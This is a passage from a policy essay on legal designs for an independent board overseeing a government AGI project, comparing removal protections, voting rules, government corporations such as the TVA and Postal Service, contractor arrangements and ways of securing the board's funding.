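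As with a four-vote rule, the statute should fix the number of votes needed for approval, so that dismissing opponents does not make it easier to reach. The president then needs at least one willing person from outside their own party. That person could still be an ally who is not registered with the party, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how carefully the Senate examines nominees.

The drawback is deadlock. The FEC has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so three members of either party can block an investigation of their own side. On the example board, any three members could hold up a harmless model or trade their votes for something unrelated. A sensible law would reserve the five-vote rule for the largest training runs and new internal uses, and let four members approve ordinary releases. It could also let any three members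 order a pause of a few weeks, since a short delay usually does less damage than a mistaken approval. But if the board refused everything for months while a rival country moved ahead, a president could much more easily persuade the public that an emergency justified ignoring the board.

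## Choosing a legal form outside the executive branch

*Slaughter* covers officers who exercise executive power, so a drafter may want to place the example board outside the executive branch. The board could work for Congress, or be part of a contractor or a corporation legally designated as private. Each form makes direct dismissal harder, at least formally, but also limits what the board may lawfully do or leaves a president another way to control it.

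| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | What it may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress, on listed grounds | Investigate, report, recommend | Agencies can ignore it |
| Copyright Office | Librarian of Congress | Librarian of Congress | Register copyrights, advise Congress, help make some rules | The President can replace the Librarian |
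| Amtrak, the passenger railway | President, with the Senate's consent, for most directors | President, at will | Run trains | Courts treat it as part of the government |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | Its member firms and its own board | Its own board | Discipline brokers, subject to review | The President can influence the agency that reviews it |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor, with the department's approval | The contractor | Do research for the government | The department can end the contract |

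### Bodies that work for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds listed in the statute, so a president cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome report.

In return, GAO cannot have enforcement power. Under *Buckley* and *Bowsher*, people who answer to Congress may gather facts and give advice but may not carry out the law. Otherwise, Congress could control how its statutes are enforced without passing new ones.

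GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, out of $11 billion that Congress had provided, and had no adequate plan for doing what the statute required. GAO made three recommendations and asked the department to act on them within a year. The department agreed, but GAO cannot make it follow through. An inspector who reported to Congress on the AGI project would also be unable to enforce recommendations.

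The Library of Congress is a stranger case. The President appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent, and no statute limits the President's power to dismiss the Librarian. The Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. That office advises Congress, but it also registers copyrights, helps decide when people may break digital locks, and includes a tribunal for small copyright claims. In 2012, when the D.C. Circuit reviewed the appointment of the judges who set copyright royalties, it treated the Library as an executive department, partly because the President could dismiss the Librarian freely.

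### The dispute over the Register of Copyrights

On 8 May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. He later named Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. On 9 May the Copyright Office released a draft report on AI. The next day the White House told the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, by email that she had lost her job, "effective immediately". SCOTUSblog notes that the President allegedly disagreed with the report's recommendations.

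Perlmutter had no for-cause clause to rely on. The statute gives the Librarian the power to dismiss her, and her strongest argument was that Blanche did not lawfully hold that post. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president fill many executive posts temporarily without the Senate, but it probably does not cover the Library. A district judge refused to reinstate her. On 10 September the D.C. Circuit disagreed by two votes to one and barred Blanche and White House officials from interfering with her work. The majority noted that she was still serving, so "it is her removal that would be disruptive", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025).

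The Supreme Court waited until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*, then refused to suspend the D.C. Circuit's order, adding that the refusal was not a ruling on the merits. The administration has since asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter, arguing that the ruling for Lisa Cook does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office during her case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

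In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, Reid (2026) thinks *Slaughter* makes it harder to argue that the Register has no executive power, but that the courts may never need to decide the question. The greater danger to Perlmutter is the ordinary procedure, since a new Librarian confirmed by the Senate can dismiss her on the first day. Congress may also change the structure. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and have the President appoint the Register with the Senate's consent.

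Perlmutter has kept her job for more than a year because the President could not fill the post above hers without the Senate. A drafter could give the AGI project's inspectors the same protection by letting only one Senate-confirmed official hire and dismiss them, and by barring acting appointments to that official's post. The Appointments Clause allows this if the inspectors are inferior officers and the official heads a department. It would work only while the Senate was willing to reject a compliant nominee, and the President could still dismiss the official, as he dismissed Hayden.

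### Corporations that are private on paper

When Congress created Amtrak in 1970, it wrote into the statute that Amtrak was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political advertisement on a billboard in Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak argued that, because of the statute, it was not bound by the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. The Supreme Court held that Congress could decide whether Amtrak counted as an agency under ordinary laws, but not whether the Constitution applied to it. A corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes if the government creates it by special law, for governmental aims, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

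*Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) extended this reasoning to the powers Amtrak could hold. Congress had told Amtrak to write performance standards for passenger trains jointly with a federal agency. Freight railways, which own most of the track and could face penalties for delaying Amtrak's trains, objected that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. The Court held that Amtrak was a governmental entity for this purpose too. The President appointed most of its board, and the executive branch believed he could dismiss those directors at will. The government also held most of Amtrak's shares and paid it large subsidies.

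The freight railways then won in the D.C. Circuit, which struck down the arrangement in 2016, partly because Amtrak had a commercial interest in how it regulated them. A state AGI company with power to license rival laboratories would invite the same objection.

A different rule limits how much government power Congress can give a body that really is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission set them. Private bodies may therefore assist a regulator that makes the final decision. The Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telephone subsidy fund that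 a private company helps to run.

Self-regulatory organisations operate within this limit. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The President appoints none of its board members, but the SEC must approve its rules and can reverse its penalties. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The President can now probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, and so could influence FINRA through them.

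This leaves the example board with very few options. If the President appoints its members, a court will probably disregard the corporate label, as courts did with the nominally private accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund*, and apply *Slaughter*. If private institutions appoint them, the board may advise but probably could not make final decisions that bind other people. A private developer's own board can refuse to train or release a model without using any government power, but the state would have to leave ownership of the AGI with the developer.

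A private form does not keep political pressure away, either. Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting as a nonprofit to pass federal money to radio and television stations without interference. After President Trump ordered it to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR), NPR accused it in court of yielding illegally by withdrawing a satellite deal. The corporation said it had chosen another consortium to speed up digital innovation. The judge told its lawyers that he did not find this credible, and the corporation settled by reviving the $36 million deal, according to IPM Newsroom's *CPB agrees to revive a $36 million deal with NPR*. If NPR was right, yielding gained the corporation nothing, because Congress still withdrew $1.1 billion of future public broadcasting money, as The Public's Radio reports.

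### Laboratories run under contract

Contractors run sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories. The government usually owns the site and equipment, while a university, company or consortium employs the director and staff. Other departments use similar arrangements for federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term work that the government does not want to do itself. A laboratory director employed by a contractor is not a federal officer, so the president cannot dismiss the director directly. But the contractor usually needs the department's approval to replace key managers named in the contract, which gives the department influence over who succeeds them.

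Most federal contracts also let the government terminate "for convenience", which means without alleging any fault. The government then pays the contractor's costs so far, but not the profits the contractor would have made later. A contractor that sues over a termination will usually get money at best. Dorsey & Whitney's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) explains that the Court of Federal Claims, which hears these cases, has no general authority to order any other remedy. By the time the court awarded damages, a new contractor could have been running the AGI project's computers for years.

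The department can also wait for the contract to expire and choose someone else. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, but after security and management failures the department opened the contract to competition, and a new consortium took over in 2006. That was a reasonable use of the power. An AGI project would need a similar power in case its operator proved careless, which makes it hard to write a contract that blocks only the changes made for bad reasons.

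Contractors are also becoming a less useful source of information for Congress. Shortly after the 2026 midterm elections, the President ordered them to notify the White House before answering congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold anything the White House considers privileged. A contractor that disobeys may lose its contract or its eligibility for new ones, according to the law firm Sidley.

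### How Natcast lost its contract

Natcast was a nonprofit with an unusually protective contract. Congress had told the Commerce Department to establish a national centre for semiconductor research, and Biden administration officials wanted an operator that could pursue long-term work without depending on each year's budget. In 2023 the department picked a five-member committee, the committee picked trustees, and the trustees incorporated Natcast in Delaware. The department had paid for a guide of about 250 pages, including model bylaws, and the trustees relied on it heavily.

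On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the department and Natcast signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. Howard Lutnick (2025), the new Commerce Secretary, later complained about its terms in a letter to Natcast's chief executive. The department had to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. It could not terminate the agreement for convenience, only for certain reasons and by certain procedures, which gave Natcast roughly the protection that a for-cause removal clause gives an official.

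The new administration could slow Natcast down without terminating the agreement, because the department had kept a veto over its programmes. According to one person involved, cited in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025), missing approvals had held up Natcast's research awards, its investment fund and its plans for three large facilities.

Lutnick's letter, dated 25 August 2025, then declared the agreement void from the start. He relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, under which an agency may establish a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. A week later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out the reasoning in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). Congress had asked for a "public private-sector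 consortium" but had not mentioned a new corporation. The office concluded that the Commerce Department had in effect created Natcast by choosing the committee and supplying the bylaws, regardless of who signed the papers. The office acknowledged that it had earlier given the opposite advice informally, while warning that the question was close.

Because the department claimed that no valid agreement had ever existed, it did not have to satisfy the termination clause. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. It does not appear to have sued, so no court seems to have considered the department's argument. GAO found that the department recovered most of the money it had paid but lost $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning. In April 2026 the department announced that it would run the centre itself.

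The argument about authorisation was serious because, elsewhere in the same legislation, Congress expressly told the Secretary of Energy to create a nonprofit foundation, which suggests that it knew how to ask for one. Congress can avoid Natcast's problem by creating the AGI project's operator in the statute. But the Office of Legal Counsel also noted, without deciding, that Natcast might have been unlawful however much control the department kept. Too much control could again breach the 1945 Act, while too little could amount to handing government power to a private body. Specific authorisation from Congress would resolve only the first problem.

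### Private auditors instead of an independent agency

Since *Slaughter*, some writers have proposed relying on private auditors instead of independent commissions for AI. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites two recent uses of presidential control. In February 2026, the Defense Secretary designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a court blocked the designation. In June, three days after Anthropic launched two models, Lutnick ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to them, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them from everyone. Anthropic says the order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

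Wilf-Townsend argues that officials would intervene less often if they dealt with auditors only when granting or reviewing a licence. Experts outside the government could also tell the public whether an official's claim about a dangerous model was plausible. Officials could not dismiss an auditor's leaders by letter, and the law could require a formal process before the government ended the auditor's contract. Such a process may not be enough, since Natcast had one and still lost everything through a letter. Auditors with a clear basis in statute would be harder to attack in this way.

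In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman proposes that accredited private testers measure what a model can do and elected officials decide how to respond. The testers would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such testers, expects them to last because of "earned credibility" rather than legal protection.

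Because the testers do not compel anyone, this design avoids the rule against private delegation, but it also cannot replace a board that can refuse training runs. A reader commenting on Freedman's essay asks what would make an administration honour a measurement it disliked, given how it had treated Anthropic's two models. Freedman would presumably reply that the public and the states could act on the same findings. That may help with a released product, but it helps much less with a secret model inside a government project.

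Accreditation is the other weak point. Freedman says a tester that loses its independence would lose its accreditation, but a government could use the same power against a tester that was too independent. CAISI's leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary and don't stay long. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*).

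State laws offer some protection from this, because a president cannot dismiss a state regulator. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of safety practices at companies developing the most advanced AI. Wilf-Townsend also cites a pilot programme in Connecticut. But states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so these laws would apply to private laboratories but not to a federal AGI project.

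### When the audited firm pays the auditor

A long-standing objection to private auditors is that they come to serve the firms they audit, because they depend on those firms for future fees and so have a reason to overlook problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

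Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 sampled factories for a new system that ran for two years. It assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

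Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

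The Gujarat results apply to the example board, whose director would otherwise choose and pay the people who test each model. The board could draw testers at random from an approved pool, pay them from a fund that the director does not control, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. In Gujarat, a technician with the right instrument could measure the same chimney again. Repeat tests of a model would be less decisive, because two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous.

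Random assignment also needs a reasonably large pool of testers. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and many of those that can may depend on AI developers for access or income. If the project is secret, its testers will need security clearances, so whoever grants the clearances will largely decide who is in the pool.

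## Using a government corporation

A legislature that wants the state to own its AGI project, rather than pay someone else to run it, can set up a government corporation. This is a state-owned body with its own legal personality and board, and often its own revenue. The Amtrak cases suggest that incorporation will not restore removal protection. But it can weaken a president's control over money and staff, and the histories of a power company, the Postal Service and a uranium business suggest by how much.

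### What incorporation gives, and what a 1945 statute takes back

An ordinary federal project belongs to a department. It spends what Congress appropriates, pays its staff on government scales and usually has to hand any income to the Treasury. A government corporation can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its statute can also let the board hire outside the civil service, set salaries, keep what the corporation earns and borrow against future income. All of these powers would be useful to an AGI project, which would compete with private laboratories for staff and have to build computing sites long before they produced any income. But the statute has to grant these powers, because an agency gets few of them just by being called a corporation.

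By the end of the Second World War, federal officials had set up dozens of corporations, some of them under state law, and Congress struggled to track their spending. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 brought them back under supervision. A wholly owned corporation must submit a yearly budget, which the President may revise before Congress sees it. It must also have its accounts audited and report to Congress each year. The Treasury sets the terms and timing of any bonds it sells to the public. The Act also contains the authorisation rule that ended Natcast.

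The Act therefore restores to the President's budget office and the Treasury some of the influence that incorporation removes. Congress can exempt a corporation from parts of the Act, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), now the country's largest government-owned utility.

### The founding of the TVA and its first dismissal

During the First World War the government began a dam and built two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and politicians argued for more than a decade about whether to sell them. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt instead asked Congress to create a public corporation with the "flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise". Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) that May to control floods, improve navigation, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions in the country.

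The Tennessee Valley Authority's three directors served staggered nine-year terms and, according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, shared executive authority equally. They soon quarrelled, mainly over how to deal with private power companies, and the chairman, Arthur Morgan, publicly accused the other two of dishonesty. President Roosevelt called all three to hearings in March 1938. Morgan refused to give evidence for his charges, saying that only Congress could investigate them properly, and Roosevelt dismissed him. Roosevelt's (1938) *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* contains his reasons, the hearing transcripts and the Attorney General's opinion that the President could remove directors for cause.

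The TVA's statute let Congress remove a director by a resolution of both chambers and required the President to remove any director who applied political tests in hiring. Morgan sued, arguing that these were the only ways to remove him. Judge Simons, writing for a federal appeals court in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940), rejected the argument. He reasoned that the TVA's work was mainly executive, unlike the FTC's as the Supreme Court had described it in *Humphrey's*, and that Congress had not clearly taken away the President's ordinary power to dismiss. TVA directors have lacked removal protection for more than eighty years, so *Slaughter* changed little for them.

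Congress replaced the TVA's three full-time directors with a larger part-time board in a 2004 law. PolicyRisk's *Membership, Operation, and Duties of the Board of Directors* summarises the present rules. The President appoints nine members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and at least seven must come from the TVA's service area. The members choose their own chair, and five make a quorum. A member whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes office, but no later than the end of that session of Congress. The board also hires and dismisses the chief executive.

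### War work, reactors and revenue

The TVA became important to national security within a decade. Its dams powered aluminium plants that supplied aircraft makers. They also powered the secret uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which made material for the first atomic bomb. By the mid-1950s, federal nuclear facilities were using around half of the TVA's electricity. The TVA built its own reactors and now runs seven. Since 2003, one of its power stations has produced tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in nuclear weapons, for the Department of Energy.

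The TVA supplied electricity and irradiated material, but its directors had no say over the weapons. The Army, and later civilian nuclear agencies, decided what to make. An AGI corporation could easily end up in the same position, with a board that manages the computing sites and a defence department that decides how to use the models. To prevent this, the example board's power over internal use would have to cover models that the corporation supplies to other parts of government.

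Until 1959 the TVA needed money from Congress to build power plants, which gave presidents a way to limit its growth. The Eisenhower administration refused to fund a new plant near Memphis and arranged for a private group to build one instead, though that deal collapsed in 1955. In 1959 Congress let the TVA sell bonds backed by its electricity revenue. The Treasury still has to approve the timing and maximum interest rate of the longer-term bonds, but not the borrowing itself. According to TVA's *Debt and Other Obligations*, the United States does not guarantee the bonds, and the TVA may have no more than $30 billion outstanding.

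The TVA has received no appropriations for its power business since 1959, and none for managing the river since 1999. Its revenue in the year to September 2026 was a record $14.2 billion, nearly all of it from 153 local utilities and about 60 large industrial customers (Dassow, 2026, *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B*). Congress still has influence over any large building programme through the TVA's debt limit, which has not changed since 1979. In *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit*, Shober, who works for a clean energy campaign group, puts the debt at $24 billion and opposes the TVA's attempt to get a higher limit before the end of 2026, arguing that it has no urgent need for one.

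### How a president gained control of the TVA

After Morgan, no president dismissed a TVA director until August 2020, when President Trump dismissed the chair and another member because the TVA was replacing American technology workers with foreign labour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump fires the Tennessee Valley Authority chair* (2020) reports that he threatened to remove others. Within days the TVA abandoned the layoffs, and its chief executive said "We were wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tennessee Valley Authority bends to Trump*. The dismissals changed the TVA's policy even though it did not need money from the President's budget.

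The next dispute was over who should run the company. At the start of 2025 the board had six members, all appointed by President Biden. In March Tennessee's two Republican senators called for an interim chief executive whom the President trusted. President Trump dismissed one board member, Michelle Moore, and days later the remaining five promoted the TVA's chief operating officer, Don Moul. The next day the President dismissed the board's chair, Joe Ritch (Camacho 2025, *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum*). That left the board with four members and unable to make major decisions, including a vote on its long-term energy plan that was weeks away. In June the President dismissed a third member, Beth Geer. He gave no public reason for any of the dismissals.

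On 14 July a White House official told the three remaining members to ask for Moul's resignation, and threatened to dismiss them if they did not remove him within 24 hours. They refused the same day, replying that the White House had given "no substantive reason to terminate Mr. Moul" (Kaufman, *The letter the TVA sent Trump*). The President did not carry out the threat.

The refusal took courage, but the letter is a weak defence of independence. It argues at length that Moul was already following the President's energy policy, but never claims that the choice of chief executive belonged to the board. It also says that three members might not have the power to appoint a permanent successor, so the President's earlier dismissals may have made it harder for him to install his own candidate. Unions and environmental groups campaigned against the TVA's privatisation after Kaufman first reported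 the threat, which may also have helped the board resist. But the day after the refusal, the TVA dropped plans for a gas plant that a musician allied with the President had opposed.

The President got what he wanted more slowly, through appointments. Four new members restored the quorum around the end of 2025, and by April 2026 his appointees held four of the six occupied seats. In February he had said he would make the chief executive's life miserable. In March he signed a memorandum asking the board to consider limiting everyone's total pay to $500,000 a year (The White House, *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority*, 2026). Moul's target pay was $6 million. A few weeks later Moul announced that he would retire in July. No document shows that the President forced him out, but a local official quoted in *Officials react to TVA CEO departure*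 (Dassow, 2026) listed the President's remarks among the main things that counted against Moul.

Moul's successor, Mike Skaggs, has a salary of $500,000 and can earn another $499,000 for performance. The package is the lowest for any TVA chief executive since Congress created the post, but could still reach almost twice the President's proposed limit. RTO Insider's *Trump's TVA Nominees Reject Privatization* reports that each of the new members also told the Senate they did not support privatising the TVA or selling its assets.

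In November 2026 the board made Skaggs's interim appointment permanent, but it may soon lack the quorum to make another decision of that kind. The terms of two of its six members, Arthur Graham and Bobby Klein, ended in May. Unless the Senate acts, both must leave on 3 January 2027, and the board would then have four members when it needs five, according to WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026). The President has nominated Graham for another term and Lee Beaman for Klein's seat. The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026) reports that he nominated four more people on 3 December. Confirming any one of the six nominees would preserve the quorum. Without it, the TVA could continue routine operations and projects the board had already approved, but could not start major new ones.

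### The Postal Service's stronger board

The US Postal Service shows what a similar body could do with removal protection. Before 1970, the Postmaster General sat in the President's cabinet, politicians used local postmasters' jobs to reward supporters, and Congress set wages and postage rates. After a large strike in March 1970, Congress turned the Post Office Department into "an independent establishment of the executive branch", which is like a corporation in most respects, though it isn't called one.

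The President appoints nine governors with the Senate's consent, no more than five from one party, and may dismiss them only for cause. Congress shortened their terms from nine years to seven in 2006. The governors, not the President, choose the Postmaster General, whom they can dismiss at any time.

This arrangement survived at least one direct challenge. In January 1993 President George H. W. Bush threatened to dismiss governors who would not drop a lawsuit over postage rates. A district judge ordered him not to, though an appeals court later set the order aside because the dispute had ended. Many Democrats later wanted President Biden to dismiss Louis DeJoy, a Republican donor whom the governors had made Postmaster General in 2020, but the arrangement prevented Biden from doing so. Although Biden's appointees filled a majority of the governors' seats by 2022, they kept DeJoy for the rest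 of Biden's term.

The Service's finances protected it less well. First-class mail has fallen by more than half since 2001, the 2006 law tied most price rises to inflation, and a duty to set aside billions for retirees' health care added to its losses. The Service borrows from the Treasury rather than private investors, and by 2012 it had borrowed the full $15 billion the law allowed. When Congress offered another $10 billion during the pandemic, the Treasury required details of the Service's largest delivery contracts as a condition of the loan. Congress later cancelled repayment of that money and, in 2022, much of the debt for retirees' health care. The Service still lost $9.5 billion in the 2024 financial year.

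In February 2025 President Trump said he was considering merging the Service into the Commerce Department. DeJoy resigned in March, and in May the governors chose David Steiner, a director of FedEx, to replace him. The governors could then still legally refuse a president's candidate, but after *Slaughter* that power is probably no longer useful. Delivering mail is federal administration, Myers himself was a postmaster, and postal inspectors investigate crimes, so it is hard to see how the governors' protection from removal could survive a challenge. A president who can dismiss the governors can replace them until a majority picks the Postmaster General he wants.

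Losing governors can also leave the Service without a working board. It had no quorum from late 2014 until 2019, and for about twenty months of that time it had no Senate-confirmed governors at all. Managers kept the mail moving under powers that the board had delegated earlier. An AGI board should not be able to delegate its approvals, because managers could then carry on with the project without a working board.

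### The uranium company that Congress sold

The United States Enrichment Corporation took over the government's uranium enrichment plants in 1993. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, if taken further, in bombs. The corporation also bought diluted uranium from dismantled Russian warheads for use in power stations, under an agreement meant to keep the material away from anyone who might build weapons with it.

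Congress had intended from the start that the corporation would become private. The law required any sale to protect national security, keep the company out of foreign control and maintain a reliable domestic supply. In 1998 the board, which the President had appointed, sold shares to the public rather than accept a bid from another company, and raised about $1.9 billion. The managers who had favoured a share sale kept their jobs. Joseph Stiglitz, formerly President Clinton's chief economic adviser, had warned that a private company would have reasons to buy less Russian uranium than security required.

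Stiglitz's concern proved reasonable. When uranium prices fell, the company asked for government help and threatened to give up its role in the Russian agreement, though it eventually stayed. It stopped enrichment at one of its two plants in 2001 and at the other in 2013, and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Old plants and a collapse in demand after the Fukushima accident explain much of this, so a public owner might have closed the plants too. The board had freed the business from annual budgets, but it could not protect the security mission once shareholders elected the directors, and the conditions in the law mattered mainly at the time of the sale.

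### What to copy for an AGI corporation

Revenue let the TVA plan for decades, pay more than a department and ignore threats to its appropriations. But it did not protect directors from dismissal by the President. Revenue could even weaken an AGI board, because a corporation that depends on sales has a reason to release models early, and its managers would press board members to approve them. The statute should let the corporation borrow from private investors and keep its income, but the board's own budget should not depend on how many models it approves.

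The legal terms of the TVA board helped in smaller ways. The President could not dismiss Moul directly, and the rule that lets members stay after their terms end has preserved the quorum since May 2026. An AGI statute could copy both provisions and also bar any sale of the corporation or its model weights without a new act of Congress. The TVA can continue previously approved work without a quorum, but an AGI statute should make approvals lapse when the board loses its quorum. If the board had approved a year-long series of training runs, most of the danger might lie in work that counted as routine.

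Political support is probably the main reason the TVA is still publicly owned. President Obama's 2014 budget raised the possibility of selling it, and in 2018 President Trump proposed selling its transmission lines. Both ideas failed, and Tennessee Republicans were among the opponents. The TVA supplies electricity to ten million people, and unions represent more than half of its workers. Its supporters were defending cheap power and jobs, not the board's right to disagree with the President. Tennessee's two senators wanted the TVA to stay public, but they also wanted it to have a chief executive the President trusted.

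A secret AGI project would have few customers or neighbours to defend it. Congress could create such customers by guaranteeing universities and state governments a share of the corporation's computing power. They would probably object if a president tried to close or sell the corporation, but they might also object if the board refused to release a model they wanted.

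## Securing the board's money

A secret AGI project might have no customers for years, so someone else would have to pay for it and for the board that oversees it. A president who cannot dismiss the board's members may still be able to stop those payments. How easily the president could do this depends on how many people would have to cooperate and whether the money keeps coming when nobody acts. The table lists funding sources roughly in order, starting with the easiest to stop.

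| Source of money | How one official could stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Veto the spending bill, or delay releasing the money | Most departments |
| Appropriation made for several years or in advance | Withhold it, or ask Congress to take it back | Corporation for Public Broadcasting |
| Transfer from another self-funded body | Control the person who has to request it | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
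| Fees | Reduce or waive them | Federal bank regulators |
| Own earnings | Replace the managers, or restrict sales and borrowing | Tennessee Valley Authority |
| Endowment | Replace the trustees, or persuade Congress to seize it | Smithsonian Institution, in part |

Annual appropriations are the first concern because they expire on their own. If Congress and the President cannot agree on a new spending law, most of the agency has to close, as happened for 43 days in late 2025. Fees are safer only if the agency can spend them without further approval from Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its licensees for nearly all its costs, but Congress still has to approve its spending every year.

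### How presidents hold back appropriated money

After Congress appropriates money, OMB releases it to agencies in instalments so that they don't spend it all early in the year. This step is called apportionment. In the summer of 2019, OMB used it to hold back about $214 million in military aid for Ukraine while President Trump was pressing Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. GAO found the delay unlawful in January 2020, four months after OMB had released the money.

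Impoundment is the refusal to spend money that Congress has provided. President Nixon did this on a large scale, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act lets a president ask Congress to rescind (cancel) an appropriation and withhold the money for 45 days of legislative session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a rescission, the president must release the money. The Act also allows some temporary delays, but a president's dislike of the programme is not a permitted reason for one.

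The 45 days create a loophole, because much appropriated money expires when the financial year ends on 30 September. In late August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, late enough in the year that the money would expire even if Congress did nothing. GAO regards this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, as illegal. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order for about $4 billion of it. The Court said the government had made a sufficient showing, at that early stage, that the 1974 Act barred the aid groups' lawsuit. The Act expressly allows the head of GAO to sue, so a board that lost its money this way might have to depend on GAO choosing to do so.

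Congress can close this loophole for the example board by appropriating money that never expires. That would not protect the money from an ordinary rescission, which is how public broadcasting lost its funding.

### The broadcaster that Congress paid in advance

President Nixon vetoed a two-year funding bill for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1972, when his administration was unhappy with public television's political coverage. In 1975 Congress began to fund the corporation several years ahead, and later settled on two years. A politician angry about a programme would have to wait years for a budget cut to take effect. By early 2025 Congress had promised the corporation $535 million for each of the financial years 2026 and 2027.

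Congress had funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in advance for fifty years when, on 3 June 2025, President Trump asked it to rescind all of that advance funding, along with more than $8 billion of foreign aid. The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213, and Trump signed the law on 24 July, 51 days after his request. The corporation announced a week later that it would close, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

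Congress made this decision openly and lawfully, so it was not capture by one official. But the 1974 Act made the President's task easier, because opponents cannot filibuster a rescission bill that follows the Act's procedure. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes, so the corporation's money was easier to take away than to grant. Congress could exempt the example board's funds from that procedure. Better still, it could pay several years' money into the board's own account at the start, since a rescission cancels money that the government has not yet committed or paid out.

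### How the Federal Reserve pays its way

The Federal Reserve needs no appropriation. Its twelve Reserve Banks own trillions of dollars of government bonds and mortgage securities, bought with money that the Fed created. The interest on these securities, along with fees that banks pay for services, covers the Reserve Banks' staff, the Board's expenses, and interest on the balances that commercial banks keep with them. The Reserve Banks then pay dividends to the banks that own their stock, top up a limited surplus fund, and send anything left to the Treasury, which received more than $100 billion in 2021.

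In late 2022 the Fed raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the Reserve Banks began paying out more than they earned. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they stopped sending money to the Treasury and recorded the shortfall as a "deferred asset", which they have to pay down from future income before the payments resume. The deferred asset had reached almost $244 billion by November 2025. An ordinary company with losses on this scale might have gone bankrupt, but the Fed can create the money it needs to pay its bills. An AGI project could not copy this arrangement, and at most Congress could give it a share of the Fed's income.

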